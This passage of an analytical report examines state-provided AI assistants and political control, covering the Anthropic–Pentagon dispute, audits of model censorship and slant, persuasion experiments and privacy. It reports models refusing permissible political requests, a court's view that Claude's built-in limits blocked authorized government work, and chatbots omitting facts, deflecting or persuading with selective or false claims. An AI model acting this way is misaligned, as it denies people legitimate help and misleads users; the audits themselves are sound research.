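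A state can also threaten to block ChatGPT, prosecute OpenAI's local staff or buy from a competitor. Blocking ChatGPT would hurt the UAE as well, because its officials and companies now use OpenAI's models. The block would also be incomplete because, as Albergotti notes, people can run open-weight models on their own devices. He expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media.

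The data centres give companies and governments some power over each other. A company can choose another country before construction starts, but it can't move the building afterwards. Some of OpenAI's models already run on processors inside the UAE. This lets the state keep its data in the country. The state could also interrupt the service there, but it would still need OpenAI's cooperation to retrain the model.

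The UAE in turn depends on the United States, which controls exports of AI technology. Axios reported that OpenAI would work closely with the US government to decide which countries could receive its products. The US government could therefore support a supplier that refused an Emirati request. But it mainly wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and it may care more about keeping the UAE as a customer than about how a chatbot describes Emirati courts.

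OpenAI has leverage over governments mainly because few countries can build a leading model themselves. A government that wants one has to accept the supplier's terms or choose a weaker product. But a weaker product may be good enough for political control. A ministry could download an open-weight model, retrain it to give the official line and offer it to the public, while its own staff used OpenAI's best model for difficult work. Citizens would then get slanted answers even if OpenAI kept its promises.

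Because so few conversations are political, a supplier would lose few users in a country by changing its political answers to suit the government. Albergotti expects plenty of business from people who only want to make their lives more productive, and he considers bad press the immediate risk of censorship. A separate government version is therefore an attractive compromise for the supplier, because few outsiders would see a version for Emirati officials, whereas a change to the global ChatGPT would affect customers everywhere and attract attention.

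### Anthropic's refusal and its price

Anthropic refused some of the terms the US Defense Department wanted for using Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It thought AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

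After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations barred the military from using Claude and barred contractors from using it in military work. Hegseth also ordered those contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and Donald Trump banned the company's products across the federal government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the cost of the March designation at billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract.

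Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

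On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that they also thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorized.

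In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

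The Pentagon's argument was serious, because an elected government has a strong claim to decide how its military uses the tools it buys, and a model that stopped working during an operation could get people killed. The argument is much weaker for a public assistant, because an unflattering answer about a minister does not endanger soldiers. The September ruling concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security, so it would not automatically let a government punish a supplier for refusing to slant a chatbot's answers.

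Still, Anthropic kept its limits, so a supplier can refuse even a very powerful customer. The consequences were far worse than losing one contract, and other companies will remember them when a government asks for something. They may find it easiest to make concessions on political answers, because these are hard to see and a company can describe them as respect for local norms.

A company would also have different options in a dispute with a foreign government. Anthropic was able to sue its own government and win in one court. OpenAI would have less reason to expect that outcome in the UAE, a monarchy whose national security adviser chairs OpenAI's business partner. But OpenAI could leave the UAE and keep most of its customers, an option Anthropic hardly has in the United States.

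## What audits find: refusals, omissions and slant

If a supplier quietly changed an assistant's political answers to please a government, an individual user would be unlikely to notice. Researchers can look for such changes with an audit, in which they ask several models the same questions and compare the answers. Audits have found that Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. They have also found that models from the same country can differ greatly, and that some American models avoid criticizing certain foreign governments.

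### How an audit works

The questions an auditor chooses strongly affect the result. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu used 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. Thirty covered less sensitive topics, which people in China could look up on a censored search engine. These showed whether a model was refusing political questions in particular or questions in general.

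The auditor then decides how to reach the model. Reporters Without Borders used three Chinese chatbots as ordinary customers do, with accounts set to New York and simplified Chinese. Pan and Xu used the developer interface (API), which makes it easy to ask thousands of questions but may not show how the app behaves. When they tried the chatbots by hand, they also saw whole conversations shut down and vanish from the history.

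Repeating each question matters because a model's output is partly random, and the model may answer a question that it refuses a minute later. Pan and Xu asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

Next, the auditor sorts the answers into categories. People usually label a sample, and software labels the rest. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), reviewers checked the software's labels on 390 answers and agreed with 97% of them. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but slant is harder. Frank found that AI judges can flag much more of it than human readers do.

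Finally, the auditor needs something to compare the answers with, such as an encyclopedia article, other models' answers or the same model's answer about another country. Counting refusals needs no such reference, but it can mislead. Suppose an auditor asks two assistants 100 questions each about trials like the jailed critic's and gets these invented results:

| Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B |
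|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 65 | 45 |
| Open refusal | 30 | 2 |
| Omission | 5 | 38 |
| Official line | 0 | 15 |

B gives 20 fewer full answers than A, but an auditor who counted only refusals would report 30% for A and 2% for B, and would conclude that B was much freer. A's users can also see most of its failures, since 30 of the 35 are open refusals, while B's users can see only 2 of 55. Some researchers knowingly count only explicit refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), for example, places selective framing and historical revisionism outside its scope.

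### Chinese models on China and on everyone else

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones, mostly from 2023. When they asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even with refusals excluded.

They also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. DeepSeek failed this test about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes, and BaiChuan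 and ChatGLM were no less accurate than OpenAI's models. Still, a user who didn't know who Liu was would learn less from a false biography than from a refusal.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran similar tests on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers were, because it would be the same for 4% against 1% as for 40% against 10%.

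In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered the model's capabilities but gave no censorship results.

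Most audits of Chinese models use questions about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, instead tested four models with the same 40 questions about 36 other countries and Taiwan. In some answers, the models changed the subject to China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 discussed Australia, then praised China's contribution to peace under the Communist Party's leadership.

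On the ten topics with the worst results, content about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. For questions about how a country treats its political opposition, the share was 23% in English and 65% in Mandarin. Answers about food, geography and education rarely had this problem, except when the questions concerned Taiwan.

These percentages are rough because CEIAS asked each question once per language, used an AI model to score the answers, and sent the questions through an intermediary service that may have added its own instructions. But a jump from 24% to 59% is too large to dismiss as noise. If a government built its national assistant on one of these models, citizens who asked about their own opposition parties could get a statement about China.

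### Omissions

Noels and colleagues ran one of the largest tests for omissions. They asked 14 models, in up to six languages, to "Tell me about" political figures, and used 156,486 answers covering 2,371 people. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, far below Pan and Xu's rates for Chinese models, largely because most of these people are not sensitive subjects anywhere.

An AI model checked whether each description mentioned, for instance, that the person had committed war crimes or advanced human rights. A point counted as expected if at least 80% of the models included it, so a description of Stalin that left out accusations of genocide might fail.

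The models that refused most were usually not the ones that omitted most. Much like the invented Assistant B, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. Among the American models, Claude had a notably high rate of omissions.

The omission results are less reliable than the refusal results. On international crimes, the models reached the 80% level of agreement for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, so a single omission changed a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Claude and Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most, which left less room for facts. Most of the 14 models came from Western companies, so the method measures how far each model's answers differ from what Western models usually mention, and it may exaggerate omissions by Chinese and Russian models.

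Deflection, in which the assistant responds without helping, falls between refusal and omission. Liu and colleagues asked Chinese-developed models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. The models deflected in about 2% of their answers in English, compared with 23% in Chinese, for example by advising the user to go through official channels. An audit that asked only in English and counted only refusals would have missed most of this.

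### American models as the reference point

Many audits compare Chinese models with American ones, which can make the American answers look neutral. CAISI counted only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it could not have detected whether American models repeat US government narratives.

Maarten Buyl and colleagues collected about 300,000 descriptions of political figures from models around the world and analysed how favourably each model portrayed them. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), they report that moral judgements varied with the region a model came from and the language of the question, and that American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. They also warn that regulation meant to make models "unbiased" raises problems, because someone has to decide what counts as unbiased.

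The Oversight Board's audit shows a different kind of slant, towards governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 its researchers put seven requests to ten models, eight of them American. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). With five repetitions, this produced 13,524 usable answers. For requests to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem, the average refusal rate was 34% for the restrictive places and 14% for the others. The averages conceal very different models:

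| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, had a wider gap than either Chinese model. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so the answer a citizen gets may depend on whether her government bought the cheaper one.

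The models' explanations did not reveal why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, writing that it did not make such material about any country's political figures. Yet it would criticize Trump and King Charles.

The models refused to give yes-or-no opinions about leaders 41% of the time, whether the government was permissive or restrictive. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, often citing democratic values. They were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often because protesters might face danger or legal trouble. That concern is reasonable for someone in Bangkok but makes less sense for the Oversight Board's test user, who was connecting from Australia.

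The language of the question affects American models' answers too, as Waight and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8% of the time.

### Law, training text or the company's choice

A difference between Chinese and American models could come from Chinese law, from the text the models learned from, or from each company's own decisions. Comparing national averages cannot separate these causes, and with few models, the averages depend heavily on which ones are included. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The gap between four Chinese models and four American ones was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. But a difference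 at least that large appeared in about a quarter of all possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups, and the 18-point difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

A better design changes only the language, by asking a single model the same question in two languages, which keeps the company and the law it works under the same. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. The language of the training text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two countries' models.

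A model's answers can differ between languages because it was trained on censored text, or because the company may apply stricter rules in the language of its home market. Written Chinese can help distinguish these causes, because mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified characters but not in traditional ones. A Western company has little reason to censor only one script, so training text from the censored mainland internet is the more likely cause.

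In an audit, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. According to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's talking points. DeepSeek has no obvious duty to follow the Kremlin's line, so Russian training text is a plausible explanation, though seven questions is a very small sample.

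Changing only the country in a request shows whether a model is cautious about politics in general. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with political activities and set each in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, refusal rate | 86% | 24% | 29% |
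| American, refusal rate | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. General caution can't explain this difference, and Chinese law can't be the only explanation, because the American models also singled out China. The Oversight Board found something similar with Taiwan, which has free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places tested. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, a gap that Taiwan's own laws can't explain.

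Models from companies under the same law behave differently, which shows that the companies make some of these choices themselves. In Pan and Xu's test, BaiChuan refused almost twice as often as Ernie Bot. On the ten worst topics in CEIAS's test, Alibaba's Qwen inserted content about China in roughly 14% of answers in both English and Mandarin, while Zhipu's GLM-5 did so in 8% of answers in English and 62% in Mandarin. A new developer can also undo an earlier one's choices. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose answer stated that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. The answer from a model that researchers had derived from it stated that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in such camps.

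The most direct test of a law would compare models from before and after it took effect. Pan and Xu tested one Chinese model from before August 2023, ChatGLM, which refused least. They call this suggestive, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may have made it more open.

Documents provide better evidence about the law than these comparisons do. China's rules require companies to restrict political content, and the internet regulator has publicly described making them do so. Pan and Xu quote its account of a 2025 campaign, during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies became better at blocking politically sensitive content. The audits show that Chinese models behave as the rules require, and the regulator's account makes it very likely that the rules are part of the reason, though how much of any particular gap they caused is unknown.

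### Models backed by other states

Outside China, Russian models have had the most scrutiny. Noels and colleagues tested GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT. Both refused very often in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. GigaChat often gave stock replies, which suggests a filter. The pattern fits an effort to control what Russians read about their own politicians better than it fits a general avoidance of politics.

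The Russian image generator Kandinsky is even more restrictive about the war in Ukraine. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that it produced pictures for only 51% of prompts about the war, while the American generator Midjourney produced them for all. Kandinsky even blocked some prompts about the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, the Kremlin's own term, as can easily happen when a filter blocks prompts by subject.

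No independent audit appears to focus on the political answers of the Emirati models Falcon, Jais and K2 Think. The public information comes mostly from their developers. *Jais 3* (2026) describes safety training that concentrates on religion, national leadership and the model's own identity. It includes about 600 examples of factual questions about the UAE's leaders. The developers also expanded 1,761 prompts on Islamic and Emirati subjects, which an earlier version had answered unsafely or inaccurately, into another 15,600 examples. They added harmless questions on the same subjects so that the model would not refuse to discuss them altogether. Only tests of the model's answers would show whether this training taught it to get names and dates right or to avoid certain criticisms.

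The available Arabic tests were not designed to detect omissions. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), which tested an early version of Jais, judges whether an answer is safe from a government's viewpoint and from an opposition's. *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives*, an account from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the test, says that the test's nearly 5,800 questions include harmless ones with sensitive words, to catch models that refuse too much. Using two viewpoints is a sensible precaution against bias, but an answer can presumably satisfy both sides by saying very little, so a model could get a high safety score and still leave out a lot.

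*Jais 2* (2026) compares several of the region's smaller models on Arabic safety tests. The average scores were 92.9 for Fanar, from Qatar, 87.9 for Jais 2, 86.4 for Falcon-H1 and 80.8 for ALLaM, an earlier and smaller relative of the model behind Saudi Arabia's Humain chatbot. The tests also cover matters such as privacy, health and offensive language, so these averages can't show whether ALLaM would give a fair account of a Saudi trial.

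Governments have so far audited foreign models more than their own. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about the country's security, according to CEPA, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested models linked to ten Chinese companies. The UAE's AI Office has tested 11 models with more than 400 questions, and a committee of Emirati experts scored the answers. According to tbreak, the test measured how well the models reflect Emirati dialects, traditions and values. A model could do well by knowing local customs, and the test would not necessarily show whether it could criticize a minister.

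A chatbot in Uganda, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen-3 for local languages, repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government, according to a China Media Project report cited by the Jamestown Foundation. The softening could come from Qwen or from the local training. An audit limited to questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan would have missed it, so domestic politics needs separate tests.

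### The assistants that governments hand out

None of these audits tested an assistant that a government had given to its population. The closest equivalent came when Associated Press reporters questioned America.gov. They noticed its refusals within hours but had no systematic set of questions. South Korea's finished services open on 15 December, so outsiders cannot yet audit them. Noels and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, CEIAS and the Oversight Board tested no Korean models, so their results do little to predict how those services will answer.

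Results for OpenAI's models are relevant to Malta, but they don't establish how the assistant behaves for subscribers there. The Oversight Board tested GPT-5.2 through a developer connection with the extra filters switched off, and asked questions only in English, none of them about Malta. Companies have since released newer models.

An auditor could test Malta's programme by having one of its subscribers in Valletta and a paying customer in Rome ask ChatGPT Plus the same questions in Maltese about Maltese politics, many times. Because the product, the language and the questions would be the same, a consistent difference in the answers would point to the programme or the user's location. The Maltese subscriber could then repeat the questions from a second, privately paid account to show which of the two was responsible.

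South Korea's programme would allow a different comparison if an auditor could put the same questions to one of the models it uses, such as Upstage's, both directly and through the national service. Any difference in the answers would come from what the operator had added, such as its system prompt, filters or search results. The auditor would need to know which model had answered each question, and only the operator can reliably provide that information.

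## Effects on users: persuasion, records and self-censorship

An audit can show what an assistant answers, but not whether the answers change users' minds. Experiments since 2024 have found that one conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions, even when the user asks a neutral question, and that most of the shift fades within months. A national assistant may also discourage people from asking questions if they think someone is watching.

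### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved opinions 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

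The largest gains in persuasion came from factors that an operator or supplier controls. A prompt telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training were 3.5 points apart. Personal information about the user added only 0.4 points, so a state would gain little persuasive power by giving its assistant access to citizens' files.

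A government would not need a leading model either. The researchers took an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the first model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o.

Greater persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information produced more falsehoods but no more persuasion. An assistant could therefore persuade people with many well-chosen true facts, and an auditor who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

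More recent models can be more persuasive than experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the chatbots by about 14. The advantage disappeared when the chatbots had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, so it probably came from the amount of information the chatbots could supply. Participants were also bad at detecting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the other side had made things up.

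In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of political candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, participants in three countries shifted towards the candidate they had preferred less. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

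A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses. Chatbots can get people to sign petitions and donate money, but the conversations that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that produce action. The Beijing students who read foreign news showed a similar gap between opinion and protest.

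### Slant without an argument

A national assistant would more often give slanted answers to simple questions than argue with people. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a similar situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use GPT-3.5 to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. For some participants, hidden instructions, much like a system prompt, made the chatbot liberal or conservative. The researchers did not mention any bias until the end. Most participants (81%) began by asking what the subject was.

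Many participants shifted their opinions towards the chatbot's politics, even when they belonged to the other party. In a second task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services. Democrats who had consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who had consulted the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more.

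The liberal chatbot increased support for liberal causes no more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved both parties in that direction. A supplier that tries to build an unbiased assistant may still influence its users.

Other experiments suggest that the slant can be subtler. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values changed people's choices without misinformation or open partisanship. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had prompted the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts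 can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were accurate.

Most citizens would know little about the jailed journalist, just as participants knew little about the obscure topics in Fisher's experiment. If the assistant described the charge and the sentence but left out her lawyers' objections, citizens might form their first opinion of the case from that account. None of these experiments tested an omission on its own, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would presumably be smaller for people who already followed the trial.

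### From ten minutes to years of daily use

Much of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the comparison with experts again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 1.9% of people changed sides, so the effect on an election could be larger or smaller than that.

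The main uncertainty is what happens when people keep talking to the same assistant. Suppose someone discusses the same subject with it every month, a single conversation moves her 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. If the effects add up, her total shift after each conversation approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If each new conversation only restores what has faded, the total never exceeds 10. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide between these cases.

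Most people probably wouldn't discuss any particular political issue with a national assistant, since politics makes up only a small share of conversations and covers many subjects. Few political conversations would last 14 minutes, as they typically did in the 2026 experiments, whose participants were paid volunteers. In these respects, the experiments exaggerate what a national assistant could do.

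In other respects, persuasion experiments may understate the effect of a national assistant. During an election, each side can use its own chatbots, and some of their effects cancel out. A national assistant would move all its users in the same direction, with no opponent in the conversation. Its users would also have come for help with something else, so they would be less prepared to resist than people who knew they were in a persuasion experiment.

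Records of real conversations could help answer the question, but outsiders can rarely get them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying human use of AI over time, notes that companies own a large share of this data. The records also do not show whether the chatbot changed a user's views or whether those views would have changed anyway.

On present evidence, a slanted assistant could influence what people think about subjects they know little about, but it would have to keep repeating the slant to preserve most of the effect. There is no good evidence that it could turn a government's determined opponents into supporters.

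### What the supplier, the state and a court can see

In Malta, the state knows who enrolled and the supplier receives the conversations. *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta* (Zheng, 2026) is a resident's account of the process. Applicants sign in with their electronic identity, let the course platform read some of its details, and complete a questionnaire that covers nationality, employment and education. After the exams, they choose ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 and receive an activation code at the email address registered with their electronic identity. Those who choose ChatGPT activate it on the supplier's own site.

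MDIA's public terms do not cover state access to conversations. The state presumably knows who received each code, and OpenAI presumably knows which account used it. If they combined these records, they could connect a conversation to a named citizen. There is no sign that anyone has done this, and the unpublished agreement between the state and OpenAI might forbid it.

South Korea's service could collect a much fuller record. AsiaOne reports that it will detect users' locations to offer relevant services. KT plans to connect its assistant to a fashion retailer, a property site, an educational broadcaster and a card company, according to 이. Depending on what those services share, a company might then hold someone's political questions alongside signs of where she lives and what she buys.

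The Korean companies, not the ministry, will store this data and be responsible for any leaks. An official told the July briefing that the companies may use it to improve their services with the user's consent or after removing identifying details, 안 reports. He added that the government would look closely at how they used and managed the data, but did not say whether this could include reading conversations. Either way, government agencies will see the applications that people submit through the assistant.

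Data will also pass from the state to the companies. As of mid-November, no single rule set how far the assistants could reach into government records, and agencies maintained that they could not open these records broadly to private firms. Song Kyung-hee, who heads the privacy regulator, had argued in September that one-time consent is not enough for AI agents and that organizations must be able to prove they keep using their permissions properly. A log kept as proof would help users check which records the assistant had opened on their behalf, but it would also add another detailed record of their lives.

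Some people may not want to sell their records for President Lee's "data dividend". *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it more sensitive than their emails or political views, and were unwilling to exchange it for premium or personalized features. Cash might be more tempting, especially for people who have little of it. A dividend could therefore give the companies and the state much more information about poorer citizens than about richer ones.

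Where the law allows, a court without continuing access to conversations can still order a company or ministry to hand over those it has stored, perhaps years after they took place. How long a supplier keeps conversations therefore matters as much as who can read them today. A Maltese court might also wait longer for records from an American supplier than a Korean court would for records from SK Telecom.

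Users may reveal most about their political views when politics is most heated. Zu compared American conversations just before and after the Associated Press declared Trump the winner of the 2024 election. The share of political conversations hardly changed, but users expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme views afterwards. Conversations in other countries didn't change in the same way. If a disputed verdict had the same effect, the assistant's records from the week of the verdict would be unusually useful to anyone looking for critics of the court. By Xu's argument, a ruler who could find those critics would have less need to use benefits to keep everyone else content.

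### Whether people stop asking

People can protect themselves from surveillance by not asking questions. The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 study of Wikipedia by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In June 2013 the public learned about PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) reports that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects then fell immediately and significantly. Reading the articles was still legal, but people now knew that someone might be watching.

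A change in the law can have a similar effect. The same paper cites research which found that Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from politically sensitive subjects after a new national security law. The paper's own mathematical model treats how much the authorities can see, how much dissent they tolerate and how severely they punish it as separate factors. It predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China if the two countries differ only in surveillance, because Russia's newer system can inspect internet traffic more deeply.

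A government-provided assistant could make people feel more watched even if no official ever read their conversations. Someone who signed up with an identity card may not know that her questions go only to the supplier. If she wonders whether a jailed journalist had a fair trial, she may ask a friend instead. An audit of the assistant's answers would miss this effect because it doesn't measure which questions people have stopped asking.

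The evidence from chatbots themselves is less clear. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined how American women used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Some feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot might flag them. Yet participants also shared sensitive details, encouraged by follow-up questions that made the chatbots seem like attentive partners. Wikipedia articles don't include such questions, so the Wikipedia result may overstate how cautious people are with an assistant.

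The women in that study had chosen to use a chatbot, so it could not measure how many others had avoided one out of fear. Zu's data from authoritarian countries have the same weakness.

Self-censorship would hinder a government that wanted to use the assistant to find opponents, because they would reveal less if they were afraid. But if a government mainly wanted people to avoid certain subjects, a rumour that the police read the conversations might be enough. In China, users already have a reason to be cautious, because they risk suspension if they repeatedly enter forbidden content.

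### Distrust as protection

People who keep using an assistant may still discount what it tells them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. It explained that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their opinion on a political subject. The warning cut the chatbot's effect on their opinions by about 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally.

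In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave them no clear additional protection. A course such as Malta's might therefore help people resist a slanted assistant even if nobody has proved how it is slanted. But nobody knows how long the protection would last. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation, while a Maltese subscriber takes the course once and then uses ChatGPT for a year.

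Fisher's results are less encouraging, because participants who noticed the chatbot's bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. People who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the warning experiments, because the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. The results may also mean that a warning works best before people start reading.

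Distrust can also make accurate answers less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The correction was up to 28% less effective when participants had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. These participants also argued with ChatGPT more and became less willing to use AI in this way again.

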